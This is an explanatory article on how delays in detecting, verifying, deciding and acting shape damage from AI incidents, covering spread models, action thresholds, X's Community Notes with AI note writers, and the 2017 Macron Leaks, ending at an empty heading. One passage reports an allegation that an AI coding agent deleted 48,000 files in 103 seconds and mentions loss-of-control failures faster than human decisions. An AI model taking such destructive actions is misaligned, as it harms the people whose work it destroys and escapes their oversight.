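# Verification Delay and Speed of Spread in the Response to AI Incidents

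## How delay in checking affects the damage

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this broad definition to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents; some laws use narrower definitions. A fake photograph can count, and so can a program that deletes the wrong files. Before anyone can stop an incident, people have to notice a problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Damage usually keeps building up in the meantime, and the amount depends on how long each step takes and how the problem spreads.

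On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. Soon afterwards, a picture circulated on social media that appeared to show heavy damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that the track operator, Network Rail, became aware of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. The bridge was sound, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The stop delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, a figure also reported in 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). A BBC reporter visited the bridge and found it intact, and the BBC ran the picture through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI generation. The chatbot's output is weak evidence of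 where the picture came from, but Network Rail only needed to know whether the bridge was safe. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, classes the episode as an AI incident.

### Four delays

The response time is the whole time from the start of an incident until an action takes effect. It has four parts.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | Who mostly controls it |
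|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the incident begins | someone able to respond notices it | operators of monitoring systems, users, outside researchers |
| Verification | someone notices a possible incident | the responder knows enough to act | whoever holds the logs or can reach the site |
| Decision | the responder knows enough to act | someone with authority orders the action | managers, officials, authors of standing rules |
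| Execution | the order goes out | the action takes effect | engineers and the companies that run the affected systems |

How much a responder must know before acting depends on the action. In Lancaster, a picture was enough to stop the trains temporarily, so the verification delay before the stop was close to zero. Before the trains could start again, engineers had to inspect the bridge, which took an hour and a half.

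The first difficulty with AI systems is that no single organisation sees all the signs of trouble. Companies that provide AI models screen conversations with fast automatic filters, pass flagged ones to slower and more thorough filters, and review stored logs from time to time. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues (2025) on generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch some of those cases sooner, but they would also raise more alerts for staff to sort, so the time saved in detection can be lost in verification.

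The power to act is also divided among organizations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a business using an AI system can disable the affected application but may need the system's provider to do the rest, while the target of an AI-enabled attack needs help detecting and attributing it and dealing with the police or regulators. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists the stages of handling an incident as detection, verification, response and recovery. The list should include a separate stage for deciding whether to act, because a well-understood fault can still wait hours for approval.

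A single figure for the total delay does not show which stage of the response took the time. A European Union database records when content that platforms classed as illegal was posted and when they removed it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 records to estimate average delays of about 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook and 286 for YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Much of the long delay therefore seems to occur before anyone flags the content, and a legal deadline that starts with the notice cannot shorten that part. Truong and colleagues want platforms to record the time of detection as well.

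Public health already times detection, notification and response separately. Under the 7-1-7 target, which *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes, health services should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day and complete early response actions within another 7. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand. Services met the detection limit for 85% of events, the notification limit for 73% and the response limit for 83%, but met all three for only half, roughly as expected if different events failed at different stages. Detection was the weak point for dangerous communicable diseases, where services responded to 99% of events in time but detected only 71% in time. Stages can also be timed separately at the speed of software.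 *AIR* (2026), which presents a system for handling incidents inside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), separately times the check, the repair and the writing of a new safety rule.

### Audiences that run out and faults that multiply

A social media post has a limited audience. Let F(d) be the share of its total spread that is already over at delay d, and let e be the proportion by which an intervention, such as a warning label, cuts the spread still to come. The intervention then prevents this share of the total:

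e × (1 − F(d))

Suppose a post has a half-life of six hours, meaning that half of the shares it will receive in the period measured come in its first six hours. If spread dies away at a steady rate, the fraction that has already happened after d hours is F(d) = 1 − 2^(−d/6). Suppose also that a label prevents 46% of the remaining spread, so e = 0.46. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured a similar half-life for reposts and a similar effect for late fact-checks on X, formerly Twitter. After 18 hours, or three half-lives, an eighth of the spread remains, so a label prevents 0.46 × 0.125, or about 6% of the total. After two hours, 79% remains, and the same label prevents about 37%.

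In this case, delay does the most damage at the beginning. The first hour of waiting allows eight times as much preventable spread as the nineteenth. A fact-checker who reaches a post a day late can take the time to check it properly, because hurrying would prevent almost no further spread.

Facebook data allow a rough test of the formula. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) followed posts by 2,551 US news publishers and influencers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Posts collected 90% of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, posts that later disappeared had stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented an estimated 21% of the engagement they would have had. If engagement decays steadily and reaches 90% of its total at 30 hours, 20% is still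 to come at 21 hours. With e set to 1 for complete removal, the formula therefore gives 20%, close to the estimated 21%. The match is partly luck, because the posts had many different lifetimes and the researchers could not separate Facebook's removals from deletions by the publishers themselves. Facebook's removal of older posts, which began nearly a week after the attack, prevented less than 1% of their predicted engagement.

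A fault that copies itself grows exponentially, because each copy can make more copies. A computer worm, for example, spreads this way from one computer to another. If the fault doubles in size every T hours, a delay of d hours multiplies its size by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of one hour, the fault is 8 times its original size after three hours and 64 times after six, so it is one eighth as large if the response comes at three hours instead of six.

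When a fault doubles every hour, each hour of delay adds more damage than the one before. The fault grows by 4 times its original size during the third hour and by 32 times during the sixth, so a team that is already late has more reason to hurry than it had at the start. The effect of a delay depends on how fast the fault spreads. If it doubles once a day, stopping it three hours sooner makes it only about 8% smaller.

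### Where the two models are too simple

The half-life depends on whether one counts views or reposts. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found a median half-life of about 80 minutes for views, compared with about six hours for the reposts in the worked example. With an 80-minute half-life, a label added after two hours would prevent about 16% of the total instead of 37%. The example also treats e as constant, but early fact-checks reduce later reposts by more than late ones do, so it probably understates the value of speed.

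Stories also last longer than single posts. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) studied 430 false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election and found 544 bursts of rapid sharing, because some stories came back. Others moved to different platforms. In simulations of single bursts, removing every post about a story after 30 minutes cut total engagement by 93.8%, and removing them after four hours cut it by 55.6%. Both figures fit a half-life of around five hours, which is consistent with the simple formula. But a quarter of the engagement came after a story's largest burst, which a curve that only declines can't account for.

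Truong and colleagues simulated a continuous stream of illegal posts and found that removing them after an average delay of one day still cut the number of people reached by about 60%. This is partly because the simulated platform removed posts at random times, so it caught many of them within the first few hours.

Growth by doubling also cannot continue indefinitely, because a worm runs out of vulnerable machines and people start to repair them. The number of infected machines is a poor measure of harm, since one infected hospital may matter more than a thousand idle test computers. The formula also assumes that the response is complete when it comes, but a repair that misses a few copies only returns the worm to an earlier stage of growth.

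Some harm fits neither model because it is over before anyone can respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed his work in that time. People cannot notice a problem, check it, decide what to do and act within 103 seconds. Backups and limits on what the agent may delete help in such a case, but both have to be in place beforehand. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about far larger failures, some of which could happen faster than people can make decisions.

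### Acting before verification

Since checking takes time and time costs something, it can be better to act first. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, H the harm that builds up while one checks, and C the cost of acting wrongly. A responder who waits expects to lose p × H. One who acts at once expects to lose (1 − p) × C, because the action was a mistake only if the alarm was false. Acting now is better when

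p × H > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (C + H).

If H is nine times C, the threshold is 1/10, and a 10% probability is enough. If the two are equal it is 50%.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same rule with different letters, as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) note that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

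Weather services use a similar rule. In *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), the threshold is C/L, the cost of protecting the road divided by the loss if ice forms on an unprotected one. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) likewise favours a warning once the expected loss from a collapse exceeds the warning's cost. These rules differ from the one for posts in how they treat a true alarm. Salting a road costs the same whether or not it freezes, but taking down a fake post before the check does no extra harm, because the platform would have taken it down afterwards anyway. When the loss is nine times the cost, the thresholds are close, at 11% for roads and 10% for posts. When loss and cost are equal, they are 100% and 50%.

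Stopping the trains in Lancaster caused little disruption. Most of the trains running at that hour were freight and sleeper services, the railway expert Tony Miles told the BBC, and sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. If a train on a broken bridge is a thousand times worse than the stop, which seems a cautious guess, stopping trains is justified when the chance that the bridge is broken exceeds about 0.1%. A photograph of damage just after an earthquake puts the chance well above that. Naomi Owusu, who runs the publishing platform Tickaroo, disagreed. She said there should be "a clear process for checking these situations before action is taken", or lines will close for no real reason. She had noticed that a metal fence was missing from the picture and that the light looked wrong, though she said that none of these details alone was proof. Spending a few minutes comparing the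 picture with an older photograph might have lowered the chance a good deal, but hardly to one in a thousand. Her objection would be stronger if such hoaxes became common, because each new picture would be less likely to be real and the disruption from repeated stops would add up.

H, the harm at stake during the check, depends on how the problem spreads and how late the alarm comes. Suppose the full spread of the earlier post with a six-hour half-life would do 100 units of harm, wrongly blocking it would do 5, and a check takes two hours. If the alarm comes as soon as the post goes up, H is about 21 units and the threshold is 20%. If nobody notices the post until it is 18 hours old, H is less than 3 units and the threshold rises to 66%. For a fault that doubles every hour, H grows and the threshold falls as the alarm gets later.

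### Holding instead of deciding

The responder can also lower C by using a reversible hold, a temporary stop that limits harm during checking and can be lifted with little loss. Stopping the trains was a hold of this kind. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms make doubtful posts less visible while assessing them, and Gruetzemacher proposes automatic interventions that can be reset quickly, modeled on stock market trading halts. If a permanent measure has a threshold of 10% and a hold does a tenth as much harm when it turns out to be wrong, the threshold for the hold is about 1.1%.

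A hold may stop less of the harm than full removal, but this matters little. Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated "virality circuit breakers", which slow a story down without removing it, for example by no longer recommending it to users. A 10% cut in virality after four hours reduced total posts by 45.3%, about four fifths of the reduction from full removal at the same time. If a hold is four fifths as effective as removal, the threshold in the example rises only from 1.1% to 1.4%.

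The harm done by a hold should still be counted. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a model of when intelligence analysts should raise an alert, attaches a penalty to every alert because otherwise the analyst would do best to issue one immediately. If C were zero, the threshold would be zero too, and anyone able to fake an alarm could stop a railway. Holds also become harder to reverse the longer they last. A platform that holds back a true news report for a day can restore it, but by then many readers will have lost interest.

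The estimates that go into this calculation are poor during an incident. Estimating p requires a record of earlier alarms and of how many proved real, but much of that record does not exist because, as Sidhu and colleagues found, there is no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. Estimates of H are worse, because someone who sees a fault after it has doubled once or twice can easily mistake a doubling time of two hours for one of one hour. Over six hours, that is the difference between 8-fold and 64-fold growth. The formula also assumes that p and H are independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it counts the same harm twice when the harmful outcome is part of the definition of the disease. Defining an alarm as "a fault that will cause serious damage" can lead to the same double counting.

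People who agree on the facts may still weigh the harms differently. Jacobs and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students, nearly all of them medically trained, to weigh the harms of switching an HIV patient to a second-line treatment too readily or too late. Given the same scenario, one group would switch at a 24% probability that the patient needed it, and another at 46%. In effect, the first group thought a missed switch was three times as bad as a needless one, and the second thought it was only slightly worse. For a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis, the method of setting the threshold also made a difference. Students who judged descriptions of individual patients were ready to treat at a probability of 36%, while groups that first listed and discussed the harms settled on about 50%.

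## Crowd-written fact-checks on X

On X, volunteers decide how much evidence a fact-check needs before the public sees it. The system, Community Notes, began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and X opened it to the general public in October 2022. X publishes every note, rating and status change, so researchers can time each stage of the response, which few other platforms allow.

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, normally with links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. During this time, everyone else sees the post without the note. X displays the note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A simple majority is not enough, since one political camp could then put notes on the other camp's posts.

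### From ratings to a decision

The main scoring model, as Laprevotte (2026) describes it in *Needs More Ratings*, treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The average of all ratings is μ, and i_u is the rater's generosity. The model also uses past patterns of agreement to place raters and notes on a common scale of viewpoints. Li and Bakker (2026) observe in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this scale closely follows the political left and right. The rater's position is f_u and the note's is f_n, and their product is the support or hostility that the note attracts because of its slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. To pass, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet a few further conditions.

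The model also pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note began with about nine ratings of no help at all. If a note has k real ratings, and r is the average support per rating that generosity and slant do not explain, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

A note with ten ratings needs an r of at least 0.76 to pass, while one with 50 ratings needs only 0.47. A good note can therefore fail for hours because too few people have rated it. Without this penalty for having few ratings, though, a note could be published because of a few friends' ratings or a lucky run of early ones. In November 2025 X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

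Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum at about ten ratings. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the program. Laprevotte estimates that technical delays add 65 minutes, with 20 minutes for new ratings to reach the model and a 45-minute hold before the note appears. A note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

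### Where the hours go

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) timed 30,791 English-language notes on health posts, from the start of the program to August 2025. A verdict here means that raters have settled on "helpful" or "not helpful".

| Hours until this share of cases is complete | 25% | 50% (median) | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to first note | 3.4 | 10.4 | 23.0 | 49.1 |
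| First note to first verdict | 3.6 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 76.4 |

Wu and colleagues add the two medians to get 17.6 hours. Medians of separate stages do not generally add up to the median of the whole, but this sum is close to the 18.1 hours that other researchers measured directly for displayed notes on all topics.

In a later count by some of the same researchers, both stages took about the same time. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours from a health post to its first note, depending on whether the post contained text, images or video, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours from the note to a verdict. The data run to October 2025, only two months further than the first study's. Fu and colleagues timed only the 6,336 notes that received a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that longer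 delays significantly reduce the chance that raters reach the agreement needed for a verdict. The sample therefore leaves out many slow notes, and its medians don't show that contributors had become faster at writing.

The two stages do not match detection, verification and decision exactly. X records when a contributor submits a note but not when that person first saw the post, so the time to a first note includes both detection and the writer's own checking. The rating stage then covers the rest of verification and the decision. The result doesn't need approval from anyone in authority, which removes one common source of delay, but nobody can speed it up.

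Most notes never receive a verdict. In the first health study, the share was 87.9%. Mean delays are much longer than medians because some notes appear days late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues put the mean time from post to published note at 65.7 hours. Professional fact-checkers are even slower. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median institutional fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

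### How much a late note prevents

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. To estimate how far each of those posts would have spread without a note, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the post and its control afterwards. As a test, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

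After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer new reposts than its control, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.6%. The average post ended with 1,975 reposts instead of an expected 2,234, a difference of 259. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts still to come when the note appeared, then about 562 were still to come, and about three quarters of the expected total had already happened.

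The same calculation gives a different result for views. Notes cut later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, which implies that about 41% of views were still to come when the notes appeared. That share seems high given the 80-minute half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues found for views. One possible reason is that very large posts dominate the averages here, at nearly 2.9 million views per post, and may keep reaching new readers for longer. The 5.5% fall also understates the notes' effect, because people who saw a post after it was noted saw the correction too. By the figures of Slaughter and colleagues, this applies to about 37% of noted posts' views.

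The largest study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), analysed 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and found that displaying a note cut later reposts by 61.2%. These final figures replace the 237,677 posts and 62.0% in a widely cited 2024 version. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how reposts change once a note appears with how they change over the same hours for similar posts without a displayed note. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour after display to 67.4% in the twelfth.

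The 46% and 61% estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. In the 2024 version, Chuai and colleagues estimated an effect of about 25% in the program's first two months and 70.5% after 21 months. Their estimates for March to June 2023 range from 45.6% to 55.2%, and the journal version of *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares these with its own 46.1%. Two different methods therefore give similar estimates for the same months. A weakness of both methods is that they compare posts whose notes won agreement with posts whose notes did not, and the first group probably contains more obvious falsehoods.

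Notes prevented an average of 14.9% of reposts in the first 36 hours after posting, counting every post equally. Measured by total reposts, the reduction was 19% (430 of an expected 2,222 per post), so the effect seems to have been larger for more popular posts. Both figures are well below 61% because notes tend to appear late. Posts with displayed notes reached half of their 36-hour reposts after 6.25 hours on average, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. If reposting decayed steadily, only 13% of reposts would still be to come by then. The average reduction is higher than this timing would suggest because some notes appear early.

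Chuai and colleagues also simulated every note appearing at a set time. At two hours, notes would have prevented 52.3% of reposts, more than three times the actual figure. The simple half-life formula gives 49% for the same delay. Both figures are close to Bak-Coleman and colleagues' estimate for removing a false story altogether after four hours. A prompt note might therefore reduce spread about as much as a slower removal, though the two simulations used different data.

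The simulated result for two hours rests on little data, because the earliest note appeared after 1.2 hours and only 5.2% appeared within four. Earlier notes did have stronger effects. In the 2024 version, a note displayed four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68%, compared with 46% for one displayed after 20 to 24 hours. But raters may agree more quickly on notes about plainly false posts, and readers would find these notes the most convincing. If so, displaying the slower notes sooner would help less than the simulation suggests.

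Notes also prompt authors to delete their posts, an effect that repost counts don't measure. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of an author deleting a post were 94.3% higher if its note scored just above the threshold for display than if it scored just below. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions where the note's author had raised a concern about altered media. That is encouraging for faked pictures and recordings, but 18 hours is too long to wait for a note if one is released on the eve of an election.

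### Whether false news spreads faster

*The spread of true and false news online*, a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, compared fact-checked stories on Twitter and found that false ones formed larger, deeper and wider chains of reposts than true ones. Many people believe that false news outruns the truth, usually because of this study. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021. According to Slaughter and colleagues, who include Ugander, the reanalysis found that false stories did spread further, but that true and false chains of the same size did not differ in shape.

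Size can also distort claims about speed. A story that ends up with 100,000 reposts will normally reach 1,000 sooner than one that ends up with 2,000, even if each collects half of its reposts in the first six hours. So the time a story takes to reach a fixed number of people is not enough to show that false stories spread faster. The half-life avoids this problem because it measures each post against its own total.

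By that measure, posts that raters agreed were misleading spread slightly more slowly. In the 2024 version of their study, Chuai and colleagues found a half-life of 6.25 hours for posts with displayed notes and 5.75 hours for posts whose notes raters never agreed on. The true gap may be wider, since a displayed note suppresses late reposts and so shortens the measured half-life. Neither group is a sample of ordinary true news, because someone had written a note on every post in both. The evidence supports the claim that false stories often reach more people, but it does not establish that their spread dies down sooner. A fact-checker can plan on a half-life of about six hours in either case.

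### What AI writers changed

All the measurements of notes' effects date from when people wrote the notes. On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI writer, a program that proposes notes through a public interface. Human contributors still rate the notes, and their ratings decide which ones appear. A new program has to pass automatic quality checks on 50 trial notes before contributors see its work, and its daily limit then depends on its record. A program with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

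The most active program is SpaceXAI's Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes them when early ratings suggest they will fail. The number of notes displayed each day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Much of this growth is new coverage. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a human and 30% had none by an AI.

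When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. By contrast, Li and Bakker ran their own program from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that people were usually faster. On the 814 posts that received notes from both the program and people, 66% of the human notes came first.

Access to posts explains much of the difference. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. A post joins the largest list after a single request or question and moves to shorter lists as more accumulate. In June 2026 the median post on the largest list was 185 minutes old, compared with 604 minutes on the shortest. At a half-life of 6.25 hours, 29% of a post's reposts have already happened after 185 minutes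 and 67% after 604. A program that works from the shortest list therefore starts when posts are about as old as the median health post used to be when it received its first human note. Li and Bakker's program could see posts only after enough users had flagged them, whereas the Community Writer had earned access to the largest list.

Fu and colleagues built a program that searches for evidence and writes a health note in under two minutes on average. The remaining delay comes from waiting for users to question a post and for raters to assess the note. Suppose an AI proposes a note when a post is three hours old and rating takes the usual seven hours. The note then appears ten hours after the post, when about a third of the reposts are still to come, compared with a seventh at 17.6 hours. The earlier note can therefore prevent more than twice as many reposts. If rating took one hour, almost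 two thirds would still be to come.

More notes do not bring more raters. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes stuck in "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings. Li and Bakker's AI note-writing program shows how a shortage of ratings can keep good notes from being displayed. Centrist raters scored its notes about ten percentage points higher than human notes, and the advantage shrank but remained when the comparison included only people who had rated every note on a post. Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes had come later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The program also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

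X's attempt to combine AI and human writers made the shortage worse. Since February 2026, contributors have been able to suggest changes to notes drafted by Grok, which then revises them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of such notes and found that the revisions made them more helpful. But X displayed only 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters. Ratings start over with each new version, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second, so every improvement adds delay. These notes may still be worth having, since 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other note.

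### Publishing on less evidence

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed to shorten the wait by using X's past decisions as precedents. The rule measures the evidence for each note in four ways on each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters far from the center. A new note qualifies if it does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published. As safeguards, the rule also requires that no rejected note has equal or better evidence, that the total support amounts to about eight typical ratings, and that the note still qualifies after one imaginary rating of maximum hostility is added.

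The precedents need not concern the same subject as the note. The argument is that if X has accepted weaker evidence five times before, it has no reason to keep this note waiting. Waiting also often achieves nothing. Laprevotte identified notes that would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established contributors after their first day.

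Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the records of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 35,945 notes that X had not. On notes that both systems published, it was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3. The mean is somewhat misleading because it comes largely from notes that took X a day or more to publish, when few reposts were left to prevent. For a post with a half-life of 6.25 hours, publishing a note at 3.1 hours instead of four would prevent about another 4% of all reposts, while publishing it at 17.1 hours instead of 18 would prevent less than another 1%. The additional notes probably matter more than the faster publication, since a note that is never published prevents no reposts.

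Publishing sooner also means publishing more notes that later evidence does not support. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen contributors, whose ratings give a fairer test than those of people who came across the post themselves. Counting only their "helpful" and "unhelpful" ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the rule's additional notes, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes. About a third of the additional notes no longer met the rule once all the ratings were in. If X kept rechecking them until their status locked, as it does with its own, 22,351 would stay published, and those were rated as highly as X's. Early publication would then work like a reversible hold. In the meantime, though, a wrong note would still reduce the spread of a true post and might prompt its author to delete it.

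In Laprevotte's tests, the rule also made it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier to get them published. A single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's present system, but only 5.6% if the rule ran alongside it. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%, which could help someone discredit a true report. A stricter safeguard narrows that gap but gives up some of the speed. A replay cannot show how raters would behave once they saw notes appearing earlier.

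Even honest raters can approve a bad note. Wu and colleagues applied an automated test of evidence, accuracy and style to health notes that the crowd had rated helpful, and only 73% passed. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accurate writing, which would be a growing problem as AI writes more of the notes. But an AI system judged the notes, and other evidence is more reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. Those notes had passed X's existing threshold, so the result gives little reassurance about notes published on less evidence.

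### Removal by platforms

Removing a post stops all of its later spread, compared with perhaps 60% for a note, but removal after several days still achieves very little. In the latest version of their audit of European Union records, Truong and colleagues estimate average delays of 87 days for Instagram and 136 for Snapchat, both between those for Facebook and YouTube. They left out X because its data showed suspicious patterns, so their estimates can't be compared directly with Community Notes.

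The average delay also varies widely by kind of content. Copyright claims make up 92% of the YouTube records and account for most of its average delay of 286 days. The estimated delay for hate speech is 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok removed content that endangered children after an average of one day, but fraud after 54. The estimates assume that a constant fraction of the remaining posts disappears each day. Some posts stay up far longer than this assumption predicts, so the true averages are probably higher.

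In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, average delays below nine hours cut the circulation of illegal posts by 95 to 100%, and the benefit disappeared at around 46 days. These results look optimistic beside the half-lives on X. If reposts halve every 6.25 hours and removals come at random moments with an average delay of τ hours, the share of reposts prevented is

1 / (1 + 0.69 × τ / 6.25)

An average delay of nine hours then prevents 50%, one day prevents 27%, and TikTok's average of six days prevents 6%. For a one-day delay, the simulation gives about 60% for the number of people reached. The simulated posts evidently circulate much longer than posts on X do. That may be realistic for a pirated film, which people share for months, but it is hardly realistic for a false report about that day's news.

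Removal, like notes, is limited by how many false stories it covers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that their figures for rapid removal assume a platform detects, checks and acts on every false story in time. They say the benefit drops sharply if the platform acts on only some of them.

Some governments have set legal deadlines for platforms to remove illegal posts. Germany and Austria gave them a day for plainly illegal posts and a week for less obvious cases. The European Union's Digital Services Act replaced such limits with a duty to act "in a timely manner". Truong and colleagues warn that a fixed deadline backed by fines gives a platform reason to delete doubtful but lawful posts, since a wrongful removal costs it less than a missed deadline. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar French law over this kind of risk to free expression. Courts often have to decide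 whether a post is unlawful, and the law's deadline left platforms no time to wait for a ruling.

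## Leaked documents before elections in France and the United States

A correction can affect an election only if it is published before the vote, and people who release stolen documents can choose how much time to leave for checking them. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, unknown people published files stolen from the campaign of Emmanuel Macron, the centrist candidate for president of France. All campaigning had to stop at midnight, and the final round against Marine Le Pen, of the far-right National Front, was on Sunday.

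*The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) gives a detailed account of the leak. Jeangène Vilmer directed a research institute of the French defence ministry and treats the episode as a French success, so his timings are more reliable than his judgements about who deserves the credit.

### The evening of 5 May 2017

The files seem to have reached Archive.org, an online library, on Friday morning, but the original pages are gone, so nobody can establish the exact time. The sequence of events that evening is clearer.

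| French time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:37 | William Craddick, founder of the website Disobedient Media, tells his Twitter followers to expect a major leak |
| 19:59 | Someone posts links to the files on PasteBin, a file-sharing site |
| 20:35 | The links appear on 4chan, an anonymous message board |
| 20:47 | Craddick tweets a link |
| 20:49 | Jack Posobiec, a pro-Trump activist, tweets the first #MacronLeaks hashtag |
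| 21:31 | WikiLeaks tweets a link and says it is checking parts of the leak |
| 22:00 | Macron's campaign alerts the broadcasting regulator, the CSA |
| 23:30 | The CSA emails television and radio correspondents |
| 23:40 | Florian Philippot, vice-president of the National Front, tweets about the leak |
| 23:56 | The campaign publishes a statement |
| 00:00 | The legal silence begins |

Snopes (2017) reproduces a BBC post that gives a matching time for Philippot's tweet, 22:40 British time. The commission that supervises presidential campaigns did not address the press until Saturday, when it issued a statement after a morning meeting, according to Arab News' *French watchdog* (2017). It asked the media not to report the files' contents. Officials also warned that publishing the emails could break the law, according to DW's *Officials warn media not to quote #MacronLeaks* (2017).

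After the PasteBin links appeared, the campaign took two hours to alert the regulator, the CSA, and almost four to publish its statement. The CSA acted within 90 minutes of the alert. Neither had to work out which files were genuine, because the CSA asked broadcasters to hold back any election information from digital platforms, whether true or false, and the campaign said that the people circulating the files had mixed fakes with authentic documents. The campaign named no culprit, and waiting to identify one would have taken a long time. In June 2017 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said that almost anyone could have carried out such a simple attack, and France did not officially blame Russian military intelligence until April 2025.

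The hashtag appeared in 47,000 tweets in its first three and a half hours and in almost half a million in 24 hours. The first three and a half hours therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the first day's tweets, whereas a single post with a six-hour half-life would collect a third of its reposts in that time. The topic was still growing on Saturday, but its content had changed. Macron's opponents had dominated the hashtag on Friday night. By the next morning, seven of the ten top tweets were in French, and more and more users were mocking the leakers or linking them to Russia. The rising number of tweets was therefore a misleading measure of the harm.

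### What the French had prepared

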